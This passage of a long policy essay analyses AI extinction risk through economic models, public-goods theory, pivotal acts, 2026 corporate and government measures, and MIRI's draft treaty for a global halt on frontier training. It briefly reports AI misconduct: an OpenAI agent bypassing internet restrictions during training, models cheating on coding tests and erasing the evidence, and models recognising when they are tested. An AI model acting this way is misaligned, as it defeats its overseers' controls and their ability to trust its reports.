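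Thresholds do have one advantage over comparisons. Someone who spends months comparing a 50% risk with a 15% risk may begin to think of 15% as safe, although it is roughly the chance of dying in one turn of Russian roulette. Choosing an acceptable level of risk beforehand makes this mistake less likely.

### Whether to aim for the minimum

The commenter who saw no virtue in doing the minimum to prevent extinction made a point economists would recognise. If a policy has already brought the risk down to the chosen level, but a little more money would reduce it much further, it makes no sense to stop. It may also make no sense to pursue a very strict level if the last reductions are very expensive and achieve almost nothing.

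In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety measures. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he does not claim that this was the ideal amount.

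In his model, a representative person divides their income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk of extinction, x. The risk is a one-time event at the end of a period of T years, with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Spending is at its best level when

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the benefit of consuming one more dollar now. On the right, −δ′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar spent on safety reduces the risk, V is the value of future life, and β discounts V because that life is in the future. The person should spend more on safety if the right side is larger and less if it is smaller, and no term in the equation sets an acceptable level of risk.

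To get a number out of it, Jones has to choose several inputs. He also runs 10 million simulations in which he draws them at random from these ranges:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without any spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
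| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or if a life is worth $5 million. These figures exclude the value of future generations. If people care about a future population the size of today's, the figure rises to 29.5%.

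Across the simulations, the best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of them justify spending at least 1%, but in 33% the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, for instance, an initial risk of 0.1% would not justify any spending. When Jones allows initial risks of up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of simulations with no spending falls to 12.8%. In the version published in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still finds that most of the scenarios he considers justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

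The baseline also shows how a threshold can mislead. If society spends a share s of GDP each year for ten years, it spends 10s years' worth of GDP in total, and each year's worth halves the removable risk. The remaining risk is

δ = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Spending 15.8% leaves a risk of about 0.67%. The risk is already 1%, so someone who accepts that level would spend nothing and miss a reduction well worth its price. Lowering the risk to 0.6% would take 23.2%, which is more than the optimal amount in the model, and no amount of spending would bring it below 0.5%.

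These results depend heavily on guesses about how much spending reduces the risk, because nobody has measured how much of it a year's GDP would remove. They also depend on an estimate of the initial risk, so the model doesn't avoid the difficulties of p(doom). Jones's highest initial risk, 10%, is far below the estimates of people like Yudkowsky. The model assumes that people will develop AI and calculates only how much they should spend on making it safe, so it doesn't compare spending with a halt.

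Weighing costs against benefits doesn't always favour caution, either. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. Anyone who thinks no benefit could justify that risk would want a fixed limit on it, even if meeting the limit sometimes required spending more than the model recommends.

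The model also has a single decision-maker who pays for safety and gets all the benefits. Real AI companies impose much of the danger on other people, and Jones thinks that without intervention the outcome will almost certainly be inefficient. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research as one possible remedy, but a country that did this could still face danger from rivals that didn't.

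## Who would carry out the policy

Whether "stop training more capable models" is a sufficient policy depends on who stops. If only one company follows the rule, its competitors can keep training such models, but nobody would train them if every developer in the world followed it. 1a3orn's first objection to Yudkowsky's question was that it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that ten developers could each build a dangerous system in the next ten years. Each has a 20% chance of doing so if it keeps going, independently of the others. If k developers keep going, the chance that at least one of them builds the system is 1 − 0.8^k:

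| Developers that keep going | Chance that somebody builds the system |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 9 | 87% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first of ten developers to stop reduces the risk by less than 3 percentage points, while the last reduces it by 20. Someone who accepts a 10% risk would call the rule sufficient if all ten developers follow it, but not if only nine do. Real developers also affect one another. A company that stops may speed up its competitors by losing researchers to them, or it may persuade them to stop too. Anyone who claims that a policy is sufficient therefore has to specify who would carry it out and predict what everyone else will do.

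### From one company to all states

A policy is easiest to organise within a company, because managers can halt a training run without a vote or a treaty. But the halt protects the rest of the world only until a competitor catches up, and every company can use this as a reason to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

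A government can stop all the companies in its territory at once. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

These estimates cover the time that others would need to match today's best models, but not the further time needed to build superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues call unclear. Suppose that further time is three years for whoever is in the lead. An American pause would then move the earliest date for superintelligence from three years away to three and a half, and a joint pause would move it to five. Only the joint pause would be sufficient over the next four years, and neither would be sufficient over 50. The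 delays may also be longer than estimated, because developers that trail the leaders can copy their methods, and might slow down with nobody ahead of them to copy.

At the other extreme, every state in the world could carry out the policy. This would leave no gaps, but a treaty that needed every signature would give each of nearly 200 governments a veto, even though most of them have no company near the frontier. Scher and colleagues instead propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They expect these two countries to bring in nearly all the others through their influence, benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and, if necessary, sanctions. They believe such a coalition would be sufficient if its members were very worried about superintelligence.

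The estimate of about two years assumes that the United States and China stop only their own developers, while the plan that could last for decades also has them make everyone else stop. One LessWrong commenter answered Yudkowsky's question with a version of the more ambitious plan, a permanent global halt enforced by a Chinese-American military treaty with tacit European cooperation. He compared it to nuclear non-proliferation with less tolerance for rogue states.

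The comparison also shows why the plan might fail. The United States and China both voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea, which went on to build a nuclear arsenal anyway. A coalition against superintelligence would have to do better, because one successful defector could cause a catastrophe.

It is also uncertain whether two rivals would form such a coalition. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that they might, because enemies have often joined forces against a more serious threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. Governments have also spent heavily on such alliances. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly GDP.

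In all these cases, however, the enemy was a foreign army that had already attacked or was about to. The essay concedes that critics could reasonably call the threat from AI neither clear nor external, but predicts that it will become clearer. A more serious difference is that a government may hope to own a superintelligence that obeys it, whereas no member of the wartime alliances could hope to own the invading army. In the scenario MIRI finds plausible, one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other is doubtful enough to hesitate. According to Scher and colleagues, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt as of mid-2025.

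### How contributions combine

The economic theory of public goods offers a more general way to work out who has to take part. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else, such as a low risk of extinction. People tend to provide too little of such goods because each hopes to free ride, or benefit from what others provide.

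Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, although contributions can combine in other ways. Suppose three countries contribute 8, 5 and 1. Under the summation rule, the result is 14. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, so the result is 1. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, so the result is 8. If the first country raises its contribution from 8 to 10, the result rises by 2 under the summation and best-shot rules but stays at 1 under the weakest-link rule.

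In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to countries and added mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by not doing something. (He also has a category for common technical standards, such as those for measuring time.) Different parts of AI safety belong in different rows:

| Type of good | Example outside AI | Example in AI | Smallest sufficient group |
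|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a reliable method of alignment | One capable country or company |
| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Protecting dangerous models from thieves | Everyone who has such a model |
| Total effort | Slowing climate change | Developing thorough safety tests | Any group that can do enough of the work |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Not training a dangerous model | Everyone who could train one |

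Even when a policy needs every member of a group to cooperate, the group can be small. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much. Similarly, a policy to prevent the training of dangerous models does not need the cooperation of a country without advanced chips or AI researchers. That country's cooperation becomes necessary if it acquires them, or if companies move there to avoid rules elsewhere.

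Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people come closer to providing enough of a public good under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. When each resident of a riverbank has to build one section of a flood wall, nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up for a missing section. But if a single pumping station would protect everyone, each resident can wait for somebody else to build it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in experiments where people contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed its predictions for all three rules.

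A halt, like a flood wall, is only as strong as its least cooperative member, but a country may have a stronger incentive to break a halt than a resident has to neglect the wall. A resident who leaves a gap saves some labour but gets flooded, while a country that secretly breaks a halt might hope to rule the world. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a table by Barrett in which enforcement is a problem for mutual restraint but not normally for best-effort goods.

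Whether a government holds back from building superintelligence can depend on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. Suppose two countries each get 10 if both hold back. If one builds superintelligence alone, it gets 20 if the project succeeds and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, while the other country gets 0 either way. If the builder believes catastrophe has probability p, it expects 20 × (1 − p), which is more than 10 whenever p is below 50%.

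A government that puts p at 20% expects 16 from building, so it will build even if it trusts its rival to hold back. A government that puts p at 70% expects only 6, so it would rather hold back, provided that its rival does too. But if it thinks the rival will build, it gets 0 by holding back, while joining the race gives it an even chance of being the builder, worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. Two governments that both fear superintelligence could therefore race to build it because each mistrusts the other. Persuading them of the danger is not enough unless each can check what the other is doing.

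Treaties can give countries a stronger incentive for restraint. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it threatened trade sanctions against those that stayed outside or broke the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could enjoy the benefits without doing anything. Anomaly accepts Barrett's explanation of why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto failed but thinks it incomplete, because the chemicals that damage ozone had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. A halt on advanced AI resembles Kyoto in this respect, because nothing else offers the same economic and military benefits as advanced AI.

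The best-effort part of AI safety sounds easier. AI Impacts argues that, without a race, governments leading AI development would probably make a substantial effort to solve the technical problems, as one country might pay to deflect an asteroid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) likewise lists techniques for formally verifying a system's safety as something one breakthrough might provide for everyone. It also uses the economists' term "privileged group" for states that gain enough from a public good to provide it even without others' help.

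Deflecting an asteroid protects even people who do nothing, but an alignment method protects them only if developers use it. If the method makes training slower or more expensive, a developer in a race might leave it out, and one such developer could be enough to cause a disaster. Getting everyone to use the method is therefore a weakest-link problem, although discovering it is a best-effort problem. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also makes AI more capable, so a government may not want to share the method with a rival.

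The smallest group that could carry out a sufficient policy depends on how the policy is meant to prevent catastrophe. A plan to stop dangerous training requires everyone who could carry out such training during the chosen period, or a smaller group that can control them. In a plan based on alignment, one developer might do the research, but the plan still requires everyone who could build a dangerous system without using the results. A single developer would be enough only if it could make the others' choices irrelevant.

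### The pivotal act

A developer could carry out the policy by building a powerful AI first and using it to stop everybody else. People who discuss AI risk call this a pivotal act, although the term is broader. Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies it to good events that "upset the current gameboard" by securing a win or making one far more likely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* says that many people learned the term from context and never read the definition, which was meant for acts that still make a large positive difference a billion years later.

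Yudkowsky argues for such an act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks people could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but that they are not on course to solve it in time and on the first critical try. Even if one careful developer succeeds, others will soon be able to build a similar system without the same care, so the world will still be in danger. Stopping one of them is not enough, because if somebody stopped Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world in six months, an open-source group might do it a year later.

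The careful developer therefore has to do something that stops all other developers. Yudkowsky's example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. An AI powerful enough to do this would be dangerous if its makers got its alignment slightly wrong. He concludes that no AI weak enough to be harmless is strong enough to solve the problem.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that a safe first project would not protect the world if dangerous projects continued elsewhere. But he denied that the first project should therefore destroy its competitors' hardware. Even before it reached AGI, he argued, the project could instead demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

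Critch also thought that merely planning a pivotal act would do harm. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would take more risks to get to AGI first. The project would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, which would make it hard for them to trust outsiders or each other. If they got hold of a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them. He wanted humanity to have the means to shut down a runaway AI, but he did not want AI developers to be the ones preparing to use them.

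Some readers thought that Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. People who favour pivotal acts generally do so because they doubt governments will act, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if nobody can persuade it to care. One reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that a strategy needs some mixture of technical and political ability, and that less of one requires more of the other.

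Critch offered a more concrete alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Several states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. The result would be as dramatic as a pivotal act, but no single institution would impose it, and the world could introduce it piece by piece.

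Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it was in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

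These are good questions, but they apply at least as strongly to a developer acting alone, which would face the same refusals without any government's support. Critch is right that the need to stop every dangerous project does not imply that one laboratory should do it, though Yudkowsky is also right that whoever does it needs a lot of power. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments can be persuaded in time. Yudkowsky's current proposal, a worldwide halt, also relies on governments.

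A pivotal act needs only one implementer, but that implementer must already have a powerful AI that it can trust. The policy therefore cannot begin until somebody has solved the hardest part of the problem.

### Professor Procrastinate

A policy can be sufficient to prevent catastrophe if everyone adopts it and still be bad advice for a single actor. "Nobody should build superintelligence" may be true, but it doesn't tell the American government what to do if China keeps trying to build it. The American government needs to know which of its options would have the best results given what others are likely to do, and even that option may not be enough to prevent catastrophe.

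Philosophers discuss a similar problem about a person who can't rely on himself. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. He is able to do this, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor will find a less qualified reviewer who will write it.

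Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because he would not actually write the review if he accepted. Jackson and Pargetter also hold that he ought to accept and write, since this is better than anything else he could do. Their view therefore has the odd consequence that he ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. Critics add that actualism lets him use his own laziness as an excuse. A more practical problem for possibilism is that an editor who follows it will not get a review.

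A government could be in the professor's position. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the government joins a halt and enforces it for as long as necessary, and 25% if it settles for strict safety rules. If it joins but gives up after two years, the risk is 40%, because its careful companies have lost their lead and nobody has written the safety rules. A possibilist would tell the government to join, while an actualist would ask how likely it is to persist. If that probability is π, the risk from joining is 5π + 40(1 − π) per cent, which is below 25% only if π is more than about 43%.

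The argument works differently if the unreliable party is someone else. The professor could write the review if he chose to, but the United States cannot choose what China does. Possibilists, like actualists, treat other people's choices as part of the circumstances, so neither view implies that the United States should halt alone because a joint halt would be best. A possibilist could say that the two countries, as a single agent, ought to halt, but only their separate governments can act on that advice.

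People can still recommend policies that governments don't already intend to adopt. The professor's habits may be fixed, but governments sometimes change their minds because people argue with them, so recommending a halt can make it more likely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and offer the agreement as an end goal. Campaigning for a joint halt is consistent with advising each government on what to do if the others refuse. A government can also adopt a conditional policy by itself, such as promising to stop if its main rival stops and lets inspectors check. That promise has little downside if the rival refuses, and it removes one of the rival's reasons for refusing.

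### Companies and governments in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risks of more capable models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

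An actualist might give this advice to a company that expects less careful competitors to overtake it. But if all the leading companies adopted the same rule while they were roughly level, none would have a significant lead, so none would pause, even if they all preferred a general pause. A promise to pause if the others do would account for competition just as well, and would allow them to stop together.

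OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has paused some of its work. In *Path to Astra*, it says it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) got past restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any evaluation or use that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

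These pauses show that a leading company can stop at short notice while its competitors carry on. While the pauses last, they might be sufficient to prevent an accident with OpenAI's own models. But they do nothing about a dangerous model that another company builds, and OpenAI alone decides when the pauses end.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar distinction between what one company can and cannot do. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised to match that commitment.

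Altman's response is some evidence that one company can lead another to follow its example, at least when the measure is fairly easy to adopt. Evaluators can discover that a model is dangerous, but this does not stop anyone from training the next one. Even a sincere company cannot slow development alone, because the steps that would do so require several companies or governments to act together.

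President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The American government could have made rules for every developer in the country, but by choosing a voluntary accord it left the six companies to carry out the policy.

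Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange is due by November.

Scher and colleagues consider these two governments essential, and talks between them could reduce the mistrust that makes even frightened governments race. So far, neither has promised to stop anything, even if the other does the same. As of early October 2026, the firmest restrictions on training were those OpenAI had placed on itself.

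## A global halt as the single sufficient policy

In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues for an international law against making general AI any more capable. Governments would gather the expensive chips that train and run large models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He would set the limit well short of superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further developers can safely go.

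Yudkowsky doesn't set out a formal argument, but his case comes down to five premises:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere endangers people everywhere.
2. Nobody can make a superintelligence safe with present methods.
3. A failed attempt may leave no chance of a second.
4. Stopping part of the research only delays the outcome.
5. Governments can enforce a worldwide halt.

The first four claims support the view that a halt is necessary, because they rule out both building superintelligence carefully and stopping only some of the people trying to build it. The claim about enforcement is needed to show that a halt is also sufficient.

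### Objections to the premises

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence requires a treaty because it could kill people on the other side of the planet. Even if data centres were legal only in Iceland, developers there could still build a machine that kills everyone. By contrast, if a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If a product harms people nearby, as cigarettes do, different cities and countries can try different rules.

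People usually cope with dangerous technologies by building defences, and other AI systems might help them do so here. Scher and colleagues, who drafted an agreement for a halt, reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are far cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have an early advantage. For example, AI could learn to break into critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them.

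The disagreement depends partly on what "superintelligence" means. The draft agreement defines it as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such an AI endangers everyone by definition. It is less obvious that an AI better than people at every cognitive task would have this power, especially if its opponents also had powerful AI.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can make a superintelligence safe because methods that control weaker systems may fail on much smarter ones. Engineers usually need trial and error to make a design work at a vastly larger scale, even when they understand its parts, and nobody understands the inner workings of large AI models well. He also considers the field immature because AI scientists have not shouted down Elon Musk's plan to build a superintelligence that would value truth and therefore keep people alive as a source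 of it.

AI systems might be able to help developers solve the problem, however. OpenAI's former Superalignment team aimed to have AI systems do alignment research, and Anthropic's alignment researchers have a similar goal. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now. But the first AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need to either align these early systems or get useful work out of ones they could not trust, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely.

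This is a good reason not to count on success, but it doesn't show that success is impossible. Scher and colleagues mostly rely on the weaker claim, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. This version of the argument won't persuade someone who would tolerate a 10% risk and expects automated research to reduce it to 5%.

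The third premise is about learning from failure. Yudkowsky fears that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready to kill everyone, so people would discover the problem too late. He says the latest models can usually tell when they are being tested, and that some have cheated on a coding test and then removed the evidence.

A reader who agreed with almost all of the essay thought that humanity might survive a first attack. If a rogue AI had escaped and people still had time, this reader wanted states to launch their nuclear weapons at data centres, and to plan in advance to make such a war unwinnable for the machines. The reader also thought it quite plausible that the AI would be overwhelmingly superior by then. An AI that overestimated its own strength might attack early, lose, and leave people with a useful warning, but nobody can count on the first dangerous system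 being weak or careless. Yudkowsky says only that people don't "necessarily" get unlimited retries, a cautious claim that is hard to dispute.

Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people. This distinguishes AI from many other causes, where partial progress helps. Someone who prevents the construction of one coal-fired power station, for example, makes the world slightly cooler. But if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut down his laboratory, Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already cannot meet demand, so if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips that company would have bought.

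The delay would probably be small, too. If superintelligence were ten years away and progress were proportional to the amount of research, a 5% cut in research would add about six months. Yudkowsky expects a shorter delay, because doubling the number of researchers does not double the speed of their work.

One commenter thought he was wrong to treat local efforts as pointless. Closing the leading laboratory could gain months to pass global laws or make progress on alignment. Several local measures could add up to a longer delay, and each one makes it easier for other governments to do the same.

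Yudkowsky's behaviour suggests he partly agrees. When politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he told them a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. The politicians later added to the bill a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have had an effect. He evidently thought the bill worth improving, although no national law would meet his standard. His premise is persuasive as a claim that partial measures are insufficient, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because a delay lowers the final risk if people use the time well.

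Yudkowsky bases his case for enforcement on the history of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated on rules that greatly slowed the spread of these weapons. They did this without the world dictatorship that some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought necessary to prevent every country from acquiring them. Ordinary people did not have to obey international inspectors in their daily lives. Yudkowsky thinks a ban on superintelligence would be just as easy for most people to live with, because very few of them want to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips into an illegal data centre.

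He accepts that states would have to back the ban with force. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have the allies destroy it with conventional weapons, even though North Korea has nuclear ones. He wants governments to announce this policy clearly in advance, because wars have started when one country failed to understand what another would fight over.

Commenters raised two main difficulties with a halt. One was that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is enormously profitable and has a low barrier to entry, so anyone with enough motivation and computing power could break the rules. The other was that states restrict a dangerous technology only after a clear demonstration of the danger. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed the atomic bombings of Japan and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and news coverage of the 1988 gas attack on Halabja, in Iraq, helped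 bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The commenter who made this second point thought that AI had caused no comparable shock, and that political leaders still believed they could win the race and keep control. The commenter suggested drafting laws now so they are ready, rather than waiting for a shock, because there may be no second try.

The nuclear precedent also sets too low a standard for a global halt, and it has exceptions besides North Korea. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

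Supporters of a halt have a better answer to the objection that barriers to development are low. As of late 2025, training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies controlled the supply. A halt is therefore enforceable as long as inspectors can find those chips and developers still need them.

### The agreement step by step

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of it explains that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the agreement mainly controls hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them using machines that only ASML produces. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts by consensus, with help from a technical body.

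The agreement would first limit training by banning any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and officials could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

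The ban would cover training runs as large as those used for some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody would be allowed to train it again. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also limit further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. Developers have released many of these models publicly, so governments can't get them back, but governments can try to prevent major upgrades.

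The second step is to gather chips into monitored sites. The agreement measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. A cluster of that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory might have. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. The limit of 16 makes sense in light of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the training thresholds:

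| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |

Someone with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would therefore need two years to reach the banned level.

Governments would first have to find the chips. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of the largest data centres, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Clusters of fewer than 100 may be hard to find, and authorities would have to look for them through sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and sting operations. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is enough for 6,250 clusters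 of 16.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. At declared sites, they could use cameras and power measurements to check what the chips were doing. They could also require slow connections between chips, which allow people to run an existing model but make it impractical to train a new one. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

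The agreement would next restrict research on better methods for training general AI, methods for training it outside monitored sites, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would be exempt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. A few researchers using ordinary computers would be much harder to detect, so the research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the agreement.

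If a country seems to be breaking the rules, it has five days to explain itself. The council can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Members can respond to a violation with sanctions or visa bans, or appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they can sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy them in a military strike. These measures also apply to countries that never joined. Members may not use them to take territory or change a government, and must stop once the danger is over.

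### How far the sufficiency claim goes

Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today". They use "technically" to mean that the rules and inspections would work if governments adopted them and were determined to enforce them, and they acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

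Scher and colleagues also made the claim in November 2025, and they warn that delay would weaken it. More chips will spread around the world, and governments may build secret data centres once they understand the military value of superintelligence. Models finished before the halt are another danger. The agreement controls training much more tightly than inference (running a finished model). This seemed reasonable because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of helping much to create superintelligence. If a model is already good at AI research when the halt starts, people could keep using it to look for better training methods. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask such models to do, which would be more invasive and might be impossible.

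Meanwhile, the models that a halt would leave in use have become more powerful. In his April essay, Yudkowsky described Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as capable of taking down the American power grid if someone misused it or it escaped human control. An agreement adopted now would stop Anthropic from training a more capable successor, but it would need tighter rules on inference to address the risk from Mythos.

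The claim also assumes that training advanced AI will continue to require a lot of computing power. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of change in OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by doing more computation when asked a question. Alternatives to deep learning, the current approach to AI, might need far fewer chips. If one of them succeeded, inspectors could monitor every large data centre and still miss a superintelligence being built elsewhere.

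Even if all these conditions hold, Scher and colleagues do not say how low the risk would be or how long it would stay low. They want a halt that can last for decades if necessary, but they admit it is hard to predict how well the halt would stop secret state projects or countries outside the agreement. Their claim is best read as an informed judgement that the agreement has no obvious technical gap, rather than an estimate of the remaining risk.

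### Why a limit on training compute is not enough

A ban on large training runs may not be enough if research continues. MIRI calls limits on training "a solid start" but warns that better algorithms and hardware make it easier over time to train a dangerous model.

Suppose the largest training runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the ban takes effect. The limit of 10^24 is 500 times lower, which looks like a wide margin. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the same capability will fit under the limit after t years, where

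t = ln(500) / ln(g)

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues, from 2024, that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. In that case t is 6.21 / 1.10, or about 5.7 years. A hidden cluster could do the job soon afterwards. In one year, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1,000 times less than the original run, so the time until they could match it is ln(1,000) / ln(g). The results for three rates are:

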